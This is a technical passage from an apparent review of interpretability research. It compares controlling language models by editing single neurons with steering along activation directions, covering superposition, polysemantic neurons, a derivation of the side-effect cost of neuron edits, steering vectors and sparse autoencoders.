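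Researchers have also looked for such neurons in models that process images as well as text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares search methods by how well suppressing the neurons they find removes the target knowledge and how much other knowledge remains. The method that left other knowledge most intact was less effective at removing the target. An edit that preserves other knowledge can therefore look precise simply because the neurons it suppresses have little to do with any particular fact.

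### Choosing neurons by the words they promote

Geva and colleagues used the output vectors to make GPT-2 less toxic. They listed the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most and searched the lists for words such as "safe" and "peace". They picked ten neurons out of 98,304 in under five minutes, without needing example sentences or training a classifier. One of these neurons promotes "thank" and "apologies", another "peaceful" and "calm", and a third "should" and "ought".

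They then clamped all ten activations at 3, which is high for this model, and generated 20 tokens after each of 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text. The Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, scored the results. For comparison, they tested a filter that blocks a list of banned words, and self-debiasing, which finds the words that become more likely when a warning of toxic text is added to the prompt and then lowers their probability.

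| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons picked by toxicity score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

The neurons picked by toxicity score serve as a control. Geva and colleagues sampled them at random from those whose top words the scorer rated as harmless, a group that probably includes many neurons unrelated to safety. Clamping them at the same value lowered toxicity by only about six points, compared with 28 for the hand-picked neurons. Most of the 28-point drop must therefore come from the words the hand-picked neurons promote, not from forcing ten activations to an unusual value.

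Perplexity rose somewhat more than with self-debiasing. Neither measure shows whether the continuations still made sense after their prompts. A model that answers an insult with thanks and apologies would score well on toxicity even if it had changed the subject. Reducing toxicity is also easier in one respect than changing a verb's tense or a country's capital, because almost any change of subject reduces toxicity, whereas the other changes require one particular word.

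All ten neurons came from the upper part of the 24-layer model, where a list of promoted words should best predict an edit's effect because few later layers can alter what the neurons add. For lower neurons, the list may predict the effect poorly, since later layers can use a neuron's output vector for something other than choosing the next word. Geva and colleagues also point out that several output vectors together may have a meaning that none of them has alone. Searching one neuron's word list at a time would miss such a meaning.

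## Why does one neuron carry several meanings, and what does that do to control?

Geva and colleagues could pick neurons by their word lists because some lists have a clear subject, such as thanks and apologies. Many neurons have no single subject. If a neuron promotes both apologies and the names of rivers, raising it to make a text more polite will also make river names more likely. Researchers first studied such neurons in image networks. Their explanation, superposition, also lets us estimate how much editing one neuron disturbs everything else.

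### Are neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for something the inputs share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether this method finds anything special about neurons. If φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations for an image x, the images that most activate neuron i are those with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and looked at the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

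In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated a single unit shared a detail such as a rounded upper stroke, but so did the images that most activated a random direction. The same was true of AlexNet, a network trained on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, not the individual units. If that were true in general, editing one neuron would be no more likely to change a single property than editing along a random direction.

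Their evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye, with no count of how often a row looked coherent. Coherence is also a weak test, because similar images produce similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that single units in image networks match human concepts more closely than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units that match trees in networks that classify scenes and in networks that generate them, even though the training data had no labels for trees. So neurons in these networks are not arbitrary axes, but a neuron that matches trees better than a random direction does can still respond to something else.

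Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A clear example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle property, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

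The same network shows how a neuron can acquire a second meaning. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Since the network had already separated the car feature before mixing it with others, they doubt that polysemantic neurons form only because some features are hard to separate. They suggest that sharing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

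Zeroing this network's dog neurons to suppress dogs would also weaken its recognition of cars. The argument is based on close study of a few neurons. The same essay describes understandable neurons as typical in image networks, but neurons in language models turned out to be harder to understand.

### Meanings that change with the corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activate individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong for the others.

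Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons they examined and for 82% of 33 random directions, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Szegedy and colleagues reported a similar result, but without a random-sentence baseline or a count of patterns per neuron.

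Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on the same subject lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentence furthest along a direction therefore has neighbours on the same subject, which also rank near the top. That subject may be specific to the neighbourhood rather than something that increases along the direction.

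A further test separated these cases. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, it sorted the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs had one, but only 1.9% had one in all four collections. Most of the associations between neurons and words were therefore real in one kind of text and absent in another, though a few held in all four collections.

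Because one neuron can carry several meanings, the texts used to choose a neuron for control matter as much as the method. The sentiment unit came from a model trained and tested on reviews, so any other role it had could easily have gone unnoticed. A neuron chosen using Wikipedia sentences may do something else in dialogue.

The study provides less evidence about feed-forward neurons because its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. In theory, the residual stream has no special axes, so we should expect these coordinates to do no better than random directions.

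### Storing more features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how several features come to share a neuron. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the features into m neurons, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

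h = W·x

x′ = max(0, Wᵀ·h + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. The network reads feature i back by taking the dot product of Wᵢ with h, adding the offset bᵢ and setting any negative result to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature.

Consider inputs in which exactly one feature is active, with a value of 1. The loss is then

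L = Σᵢ Iᵢ·(1 − max(0, ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ·max(0, Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to recover the active feature. The second is interference, the loss from features that seem to be active because their directions overlap with the active one's. The network's max(0, ·) sets negative readings to zero, so a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss. Without it, any overlap would add to the loss, and a network could never gain by storing more features than it has neurons.

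Three equally important features can therefore share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If feature 2 alone is active, the readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the network correctly outputs 0, 1 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel and the output is zero.

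The scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about one in twenty inputs with an active feature has more than one. At 50%, more than half do, so the scheme usually fails. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity in a model with two neurons and five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

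Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions. The tense neuron in Bau and colleagues' translation model, which is positive for the present and negative for the past, seems to represent such a pair. Sharing the neuron does no harm here, because changing the tense requires raising one feature and lowering the other.

### Editing one of three features

Suppose we want to raise feature 2 in the triangle. We could raise the second neuron, which has a large weight on feature 2, or move along the feature's direction. The table shows how each option changes the three readings.

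| Edit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the second neuron by 1 | 0 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| Move 1 along W₂ | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

To get the same effect on feature 2, we would have to raise the neuron by about 1.15, which lowers feature 3 by 1. Moving along the direction lowers two features by 0.5 each, so the total side effect is the same but is split between two features.

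Interference remains under both methods, and no other edit could remove it. The three directions sum to zero, so the three readings, ignoring offsets, always sum to zero as well. Raising one reading therefore lowers at least one of the others.

The less harmful method depends on what the text already contains. If feature 3 is active at 1, raising the neuron by 1.15 reduces the feature's reading to zero, while moving along the direction reduces it to 0.5. If feature 1 is active instead, raising the neuron leaves its reading unchanged, while moving along the direction halves it. If no feature is active, neither edit appears to have side effects, because the network sets negative readings to zero. A test on neutral prompts could therefore miss side effects that appear when the text activates other features.

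### When do features line up with neurons?

The triangle in this model can point any way, because rotating all three directions together leaves the dot products between them, and therefore the output, unchanged. So whether a neuron matches a feature in a network like this depends on chance. If we turn the triangle by 30 degrees, for example, W₂ lies exactly along the second neuron and the two edits become identical.

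In feed-forward layers, max(0, ·) acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the feature directions, so the two need not match.

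To see how often neurons match single features, Elhage and colleagues also added max(0, ·) to the small layer and trained it with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. When they were active only 5% to 8% of the time, each of the five neurons represented more than one feature. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting.

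The three features that share two neurons here form a binary code rather than a triangle. One feature activates both neurons, and each of the others activates only one. The effect of editing one neuron therefore depends on whether the other is on. If the first neuron is off, turning on the second produces the feature that uses the second neuron alone. If the first is on, turning on the second replaces the first neuron's feature with the one that uses both.

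This network only has to reproduce its input, which doesn't require the max(0, ·) in its small layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network on a task that does, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. As before, neurons represented single features when the features were common, and all became highly polysemantic when each feature was active only 0.1% of the time. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature each.

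In these networks, a neuron that responds mainly to one feature can have a larger effect on another, which is a problem for anyone who chooses neurons by what activates them. One neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −0.5 for feature B, but output weights of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. Its activation is 2 when A is 1, but only 0.5 when B is −1. It therefore looks like a detector for A, yet raising its activation by 1 changes the output for A by 0.5 and the output for B by 2. In normal operation this does little harm, because another neuron suppresses the false signal for B whenever A is present. But an experimenter who raises the first neuron directly leaves the second one unchanged, so the false signal for B remains.

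Nobody knows how common this arrangement is in language models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour generalises. Superposition may also not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a widely accepted explanation but also cites Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations. If that happens often, even a model with enough neurons for every feature could have polysemantic ones. The cause makes little difference to someone editing a neuron, because the edit changes all of its features either way.

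### Which features have their own neuron in a language model?

The toy models predict that common, important features get their own neurons and rare ones share neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for both kinds of neuron in seven Pythia models, which are transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect more than 100 features, with each probe using at most k feed-forward neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron detects the feature.

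Two-word expressions such as "social security" are good candidates for sharing neurons because there are far more of them than neurons, each is rare, and only one can end at any given word. For each of 21 expressions, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the early layers that responded to the expression but hardly ever to either word in other combinations. The neurons were almost perfect detectors when judged by this test alone.

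On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". Looking only at the examples that activated it most strongly would not have revealed this, because in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were the same fragment of German words starting with "Schönhe".

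The models could still recognise the expressions by combining neurons. Three neurons in the same layer each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, but those other phrases differed between neurons. Adding the three activations therefore separated "social security" from nearly every other word pair in the data. Raising the activation of only one would probably give later layers an ambiguous signal, though Gurnee and colleagues did not try to steer the text this way.

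Features that describe a whole passage, by contrast, sometimes had a neuron almost to themselves. Some neurons in the middle layers were active almost only in French, in Go code, or in patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Such a feature applies to every token in a long passage, so interference would do harm throughout, and it can be active together with many other features. By the logic of the toy models, both properties make a feature less likely to share a neuron.

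Gurnee and colleagues then set these neurons to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model may have more neurons that carry the same information, so removing one would matter less. But we can't infer from this whether clamping that neuron at a high value would make the model write French.

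Even these neurons may have other roles. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many code neurons switched off inside comments. To rule out a rare second meaning, researchers would have to search billions of tokens without knowing what to look for.

A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for particular sports, for gender and for whether a person is alive. A probe for living female footballers would need three neurons, but each would have a clear meaning. This is much better for control than superposition, because one could set each neuron deliberately.

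### The cost of editing one neuron

We can now estimate how much we must change one neuron to control a feature that is spread across many. Suppose that later layers read the feature as r = v·h, where h is the activation vector and v is a unit vector with weight vᵢ on neuron i. We want to raise r by c.

Changing neuron i by δ changes r by vᵢ·δ, so we need

δ = c/vᵢ

This edit moves the state by a distance |δ| along the neuron's axis. Only a movement of length c lies along v, and the rest is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the length of the rest is

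√(δ² − c²) = c·√(1/vᵢ² − 1)

If vᵢ is 0.9, shifting the feature by 1 also moves the state 0.48 off the feature's direction. If vᵢ is 0.5, the same shift moves the state 1.73 off that direction, which is more than the intended shift. The intended and off-direction movements are equal when vᵢ is about 0.71.

When we edit several neurons, the best method is to change each in proportion to its weight. The movement off the feature is then c·√(1/s − 1), where s is the sum of the edited neurons' squared weights. This movement depends on the edited neurons' share of the squared weight, not on how many there are. Editing one neuron with a weight of 0.5 causes the same movement off the feature as editing 25 neurons with weights of 0.1, because s is 0.25 in both cases.

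The table applies this, with c = 1, to the earlier example of grammatical number, a feature with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons. The last column shows the typical change in another feature whose weights on the same 100 neurons are randomly 0.1 or −0.1.

| Neurons edited | Change in each | Movement off the feature | Typical change in another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.95 | 1 |
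| 5 | 2 | 4.36 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With one neuron, every other feature changes by as much as the target, since nothing about the edit distinguishes them. Spreading the edit over 25 neurons reduces the typical side effect to a fifth, because the other features' weights partly cancel. With all 100 neurons, the edit moves entirely along the target feature, but other features still change by about 0.1 because their directions aren't exactly at right angles to it. This is the same interference as in the triangle, but much weaker, because 100 dimensions have more room than two for directions that are nearly at right angles.

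The calculation assumes that later layers respond linearly to the feature and do not correct the edit. Both assumptions are most doubtful for large edits. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling the activations in one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off. A change of 10 in one neuron may therefore have effects that a change of 0.1 never has, and some of those effects could cancel the intended shift. Much of the movement off the feature might also have no effect on later layers, in which case that movement does no harm.

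With these reservations, the formula helps explain why a neuron can control a property even when many others detect it. In the earlier example with "greet" and "greets", the next layer computed 0·A + 1·B + 3·C. Scaled to length 1, the weights are 0, 0.32 and 0.95. To shift the state by 1 along the direction of these weights, editing C also moves it 0.33 away from that direction, and editing B moves it 3 away. Editing A can't produce the shift at all. Similarly, the sentiment unit may have had a large weight in the model's predictions, although about a hundred random units together could detect sentiment equally well.

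The formula can also be used to quantify Bau and colleagues' conjecture that number and gender are harder to control than tense because they are more distributed. If number were spread as in the table, editing five neurons would move the state more than four times as far off the feature's direction as along it. Nobody has measured the decoder's real weights, but one could estimate them from how steeply the decoder's preference for a plural word over a singular one changes with each neuron's activation. One could then check whether properties with a larger share in their top neurons are easier to control.

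The formula compares edits that shift the feature by the same amount, so the bird experiment in GPT-2 doesn't test it. Suau and colleagues clamped more units to make the edit stronger, and each extra unit increased the total shift as well as spreading the edit more widely. GPT-2 may have repeated "bird" with 200 units clamped simply because the total shift was too large.

Some translation results are hard to reconcile with the formula if movement off the feature always does damage. Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron in their Chinese model to −50 and still got a sensible sentence. An edit that large must have moved the state a long way, so the decoder either limited its effect or used that neuron for little besides tense.

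## Why did researchers turn from neurons to directions?

Researchers were using directions before anyone clamped the sentiment unit. This doesn't fit well with a simple history in which they tried single neurons, found that most carry several meanings, and moved on to directions. The first papers on steering language models with vectors also mostly give other reasons for choosing directions.

### Directions before and alongside the neuron experiments

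A word-vector model stores one vector for each word, trained to predict nearby words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that the vector for "Madrid", minus "Spain", plus "France", is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) cites an earlier finding that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to "Queen". Subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" gives a direction from a country to its capital, which can be used without knowing what the individual entries of the vectors represent.

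In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) name two precursors to steering a language model with a vector: these word vectors, and work from 2016 that changed a "smile" dimension inside image generators.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, moved the state of a language model along a direction while it was reading a sentence. This was in the same year as Bau and colleagues' preprint on translation neurons. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, the same size as the one in which Lakretz and colleagues later found their two number units. It sometimes chose the wrong verb form when another noun stood between subject and verb, and the experiment tried to correct those mistakes:

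1. Train probes to predict from the activations whether the main verb will be singular or plural, one each for the output h and the memory c of each layer.
2. Let the model read a test sentence up to its subject, then stop.
3. Compare each probe's prediction with the correct answer, and compute the gradient of the error, which shows how to change the activations to reduce the error fastest.
4. Move the activations a small step that way and let the model read on.

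For a logistic probe with weights w, the edit comes to

h := h + 0.5·(y − p)·w

where p is the probe's probability for "plural" and y is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. With a plural subject and p = 0.3, the edit adds 0.35·w. If the probe is already right, with p = 0.95, the edit adds only 0.025·w. Every unit with a non-zero weight changes.

After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". An edit at "estimate" made "suggests" roughly twice as likely as "suggest" and hardly changed the predictions for the words in between. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences. On nonsense versions, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

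These percentages make the gains look larger than they are. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, so the larger rise is from 32 correct sentences to 35, and the other is from 261 to 279 out of 369. Overall, the procedure repaired a net 21 of 117 errors. It also needs the correct answer in step 3, so it tests whether an experimenter can push the model to a chosen verb form. Giulianelli and colleagues kept the step size small and found no strong change in perplexity, so a larger one might have repaired more errors.

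The edit's effect lasted. At later words, the probes still predicted grammatical number more accurately than without the edit, even from the gates, which the edit had not changed directly. But the direction depended on the position in the sentence. Probes trained at the subject worked poorly a few words later, and Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the LSTM stores number in one form around the subject and in another for the words that follow. Anyone who applies a direction at a different point in the sentence therefore has to check that it still represents the same feature.

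### Subtracting two averages

One can find a direction without training a probe. The simplest recipe takes two sets of texts that differ in the target property, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

d = mean(h | positive texts) − mean(h | negative texts)

The table works through an example with three neurons and four reviews.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
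| Positive review A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Positive review B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Positive mean | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Negative review C | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Negative review D | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Negative mean | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference d | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Neuron 3 varies widely from review to review, but its average is the same in both sets, so it has no weight in d. To make a state more positive, we add a multiple of d. Adding d once to a new negative review's activations changes them from (0, −0.4, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4, 0.7). The component along d rises from −0.32, close to the negative set's average of −0.34, to 0.68, close to the positive set's average of 0.66.

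Adding the positive mean without subtracting the negative one would also raise neuron 3 by 0.5, which has nothing to do with sentiment. But subtracting removes only what the two sets have in common. If the positive reviews were about restaurants and the negative ones about hotels, d would also point from hotels to restaurants, and adding more reviews of the same kind would not help.

Matched pairs reduce this problem. Turner and colleagues use a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They take the difference between the two prompts' activations at a chosen layer, multiply it by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and add it to the residual stream. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference over many pairs, such as factual and made-up answers, and add the average at every token after the user's prompt.

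Researchers who edited neurons had been using the same averages. Bau and colleagues calculated their clamping value from the mean activations for the two classes. Antverg and Belinkov added a multiple of the difference between the class means, but only to their top-ranked neurons. If they had edited the whole layer, they would have been steering along a difference-in-means direction. Moving from selected neurons to directions was therefore a small technical step, and it avoids the deviation from that direction caused by editing only some of the neurons.

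Even with averaging, a direction that detects a property won't necessarily control it. The vector d measures how activations differ between two sets of texts, but later layers may not use all of that difference, or may respond to the property along a somewhat different direction.

### Sentiment as a direction

The closest counterpart to the sentiment unit in transformers is the sentiment direction that Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-2 and Pythia models short reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They then used five methods, including the difference in means and a logistic probe, to compute the direction from the residual stream at the adjective.

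The methods found largely similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the probe's direction was 0.99, where 1 means identical. The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.73, and no method's direction had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. None of the directions was sparse, so there was no single "sentiment coordinate" to clamp. Tigges and colleagues had expected this because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

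To test whether the models use the direction, they copied its value between texts of opposite sentiment. If h and h′ are the activation vectors of two such texts and d has length 1, the edit is

h := h − (h·d)·d + (h′·d)·d

This replaces the component of h along d with that of h′ and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Tigges and colleagues note that this is the same as copying one neuron's value after rotating the axes so that d becomes one of them. They then checked whether the model's preference between positive and negative words flipped. The table gives the share of flips in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the best layer for each direction. The Stanford column uses 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews.

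| Direction | Template reviews | Stanford phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for this edit | 100% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The optimised direction comes from distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until copying along it has the largest possible effect. Although it was trained only on template reviews, it flipped about 246 of the 460 real pairs. The mean difference, which is the easiest direction to compute and came from the same template reviews, flipped about 80. Searching for two or three directions at once gave no further improvement on the Stanford phrases.

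Tigges and colleagues tested how much of GPT-2 small's handling of sentiment depends on this one direction. They identified nine attention heads that are mostly responsible for its predictions on the template reviews. Copying the heads' complete values at the adjective and the verb flipped 97% of the predictions, and copying only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%.

They also removed the direction from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, at every token and in every layer. Accuracy on Stanford reviews that the model had classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full drop. Although commas carry no sentiment themselves, the model apparently stores the sentiment of the preceding phrase there and uses it later. An edit applied only to words like "awful" would miss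 this stored sentiment, which is a reason to steer at every position.

Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by less than 1%. This control is useful but weak, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to everything the model represents, so removing it barely changes the state. A harder test would have been to remove a direction for tense or topic along which the state varies as much as it does along the sentiment direction.

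Radford and colleagues presented ten clamped samples without a success rate or a comparison with other units. Tigges and colleagues counted the outcomes for hundreds of texts, used values that the model produces by itself, and compared the results with random directions. Their results show that the models use the direction, but they mostly measured a preference between a few words, which is a much narrower test than having a model write a review.

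They report testing generated text with a single prompt, a positive film review for GPT-2 small to continue. As they subtracted larger multiples of the direction, up to 17, the continuations gradually became more negative "without completely destroying the coherence" of the text. They say they are wary of pushing activations so far outside the usual range. A test on one prompt is no stronger evidence of control over generated text than a test on ten samples.

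The comparison also does not show whether the direction works better than a neuron, because the two experiments used different architectures and the flip table has no entry for the best single coordinate. Researchers could easily add that entry by copying each of the stream's coordinates between the same pairs of texts and counting the flips.

Tigges and colleagues also found that a few individual feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small contribute to the direction, with output vectors that point strongly along it. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another to "but" after "not bad". Such neurons seem to correct the running sentiment value when a phrase reverses the meaning of a word. In 27 examples with negations, most negated words changed sign along the direction between the first layer and the tenth. These neurons have clear functions, but their roles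 are so narrow that they would make poor controls for sentiment in general.

Researchers don't yet know whether sentiment is a single direction. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the sentiment direction they found might split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that one direction may not capture sentiment fully, and investigates this with pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively in different kinds of usage.

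### What reasons did the first steering papers give?

If researchers had turned to directions because of polysemantic neurons, the early papers on steering vectors should mention these neurons, or at least explain why the sentiment neuron needed a successor.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) hypothesized that a trained model already contains the information needed to produce any given sentence. They chose to edit hidden states because earlier methods that did so had succeeded. They cited adapters (small trainable layers inserted into a network), the Plug and Play method of Dathathri and colleagues, and offsets between sentence vectors. The body of the paper mentions neither polysemantic neurons nor the sentiment neuron.

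Turner and colleagues wanted to control text generation without labelled data or optimisation, and their method lets users specify what they want in ordinary language. A later version of their paper cites Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition as the source of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, but doesn't use them to argue that single neurons are unsuitable.

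*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which shifts activations to make a model's answers more truthful, cites literature suggesting that activation space contains interpretable directions that play a causal role. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues call their approach "top-down" and say it draws on cognitive neuroscience. The table lists each text's motives and whether it mentions polysemantic neurons or the sentiment neuron.

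| Work | Stated motive | Mentions either? |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Earlier edits to hidden states had worked | Not in the body |
| Turner and colleagues | Control without labels or optimisation | Not in the review of related work |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | Directions seem interpretable and causal | Not where it introduces the method |
| Zou and colleagues | Insights from cognitive neuroscience | Not in the abstract |

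The rows are not equally strong evidence. The last two draw on an abstract or an introductory passage, which has little room to explain motives, so the omission there means little. Subramani and colleagues' paper is the clearest case, because polysemantic neurons appear nowhere in its argument.

A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), comes closest to rejecting neurons. It contrasts representation engineering with attempts to break a network into individual units, and focuses on activation across a whole population of neurons. But this is a choice about the level at which to study a network, and researchers could make it without having seen any neuron edit fail.

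Researchers who do mention the sentiment neuron treat it as evidence for directions. Tigges and colleagues cite Radford and colleagues' result as implying a linear representation of sentiment. If a neuron is a special case of a direction, later researchers did not turn away from the neuron result but only dropped the requirement that a direction line up with an axis.

Polysemantic neurons may have mattered despite these omissions. Researchers may have taken the problem for granted, or tried neurons without success and never written about it. Polysemantic neurons could also explain why directions worked well enough to become popular, even if nobody adopted directions for that reason.

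### Architecture, convenience and damage

Another possible explanation is that transformers replaced LSTMs over the same period. Without the LSTM's gates, a feature is less likely to align with a single coordinate of the residual stream, so researchers will want to edit the stream along a direction.

But researchers could still edit individual neurons in transformers instead of the residual stream. Feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis, and Suau and colleagues were clamping them in GPT-2 by 2020. Giulianelli and colleagues, meanwhile, used a direction in an LSTM, although they could realistically have edited single units. The change of architecture probably made directions more attractive without making them necessary.

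Convenience is a better-supported explanation, because Turner and colleagues give it as their reason. Suau and colleagues could also find expert units quickly, but they needed hundreds of labelled sentences for each concept, while a steering vector can be computed from two short prompts. Using a difference in means also avoids ranking neurons, a step where Antverg and Belinkov's three methods had produced different results. With a direction, the experimenter only has to choose a layer and a strength.

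None of the early steering papers gives the harm done by large edits to one neuron as a motive, although it is a good theoretical reason to spread the change, and Bau and colleagues' translations showed such harm in practice. The published comparisons didn't favour spreading the change either. In Suau and colleagues' test, which favoured clamping, clamping units damaged fluency much less than the Plug and Play method, which spreads its changes over many activations. Subramani and colleagues and Turner and colleagues nevertheless both name Plug and Play as a forerunner.

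The best-documented reason for the shift is therefore convenience, and the change of architecture probably contributed. But *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current steering methods change thousands of neurons at once, leaving researchers to work out which of them mattered. Most methods also assume that the effect of an edit grows in proportion to its size, because many behaviours look approximately linear in activation space.

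### Sparse autoencoders and the return of the single unit

Polysemantic neurons motivated a separate line of research. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, researchers could try to learn the features' directions and treat each direction as a new unit. Bricken and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), using sparse autoencoders. According to Ernst and colleagues, such work assumes that the network's own neurons are not a sparse enough basis.

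A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations f, and then rebuilds h from them:

f = max(0, A·h + a)

h′ = D·f + b

Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises

‖h − h′‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The squared term favors an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty favors using few features at a time. The L1 penalty on Radford and colleagues' probe works similarly, but it limits the number of weights the probe uses.

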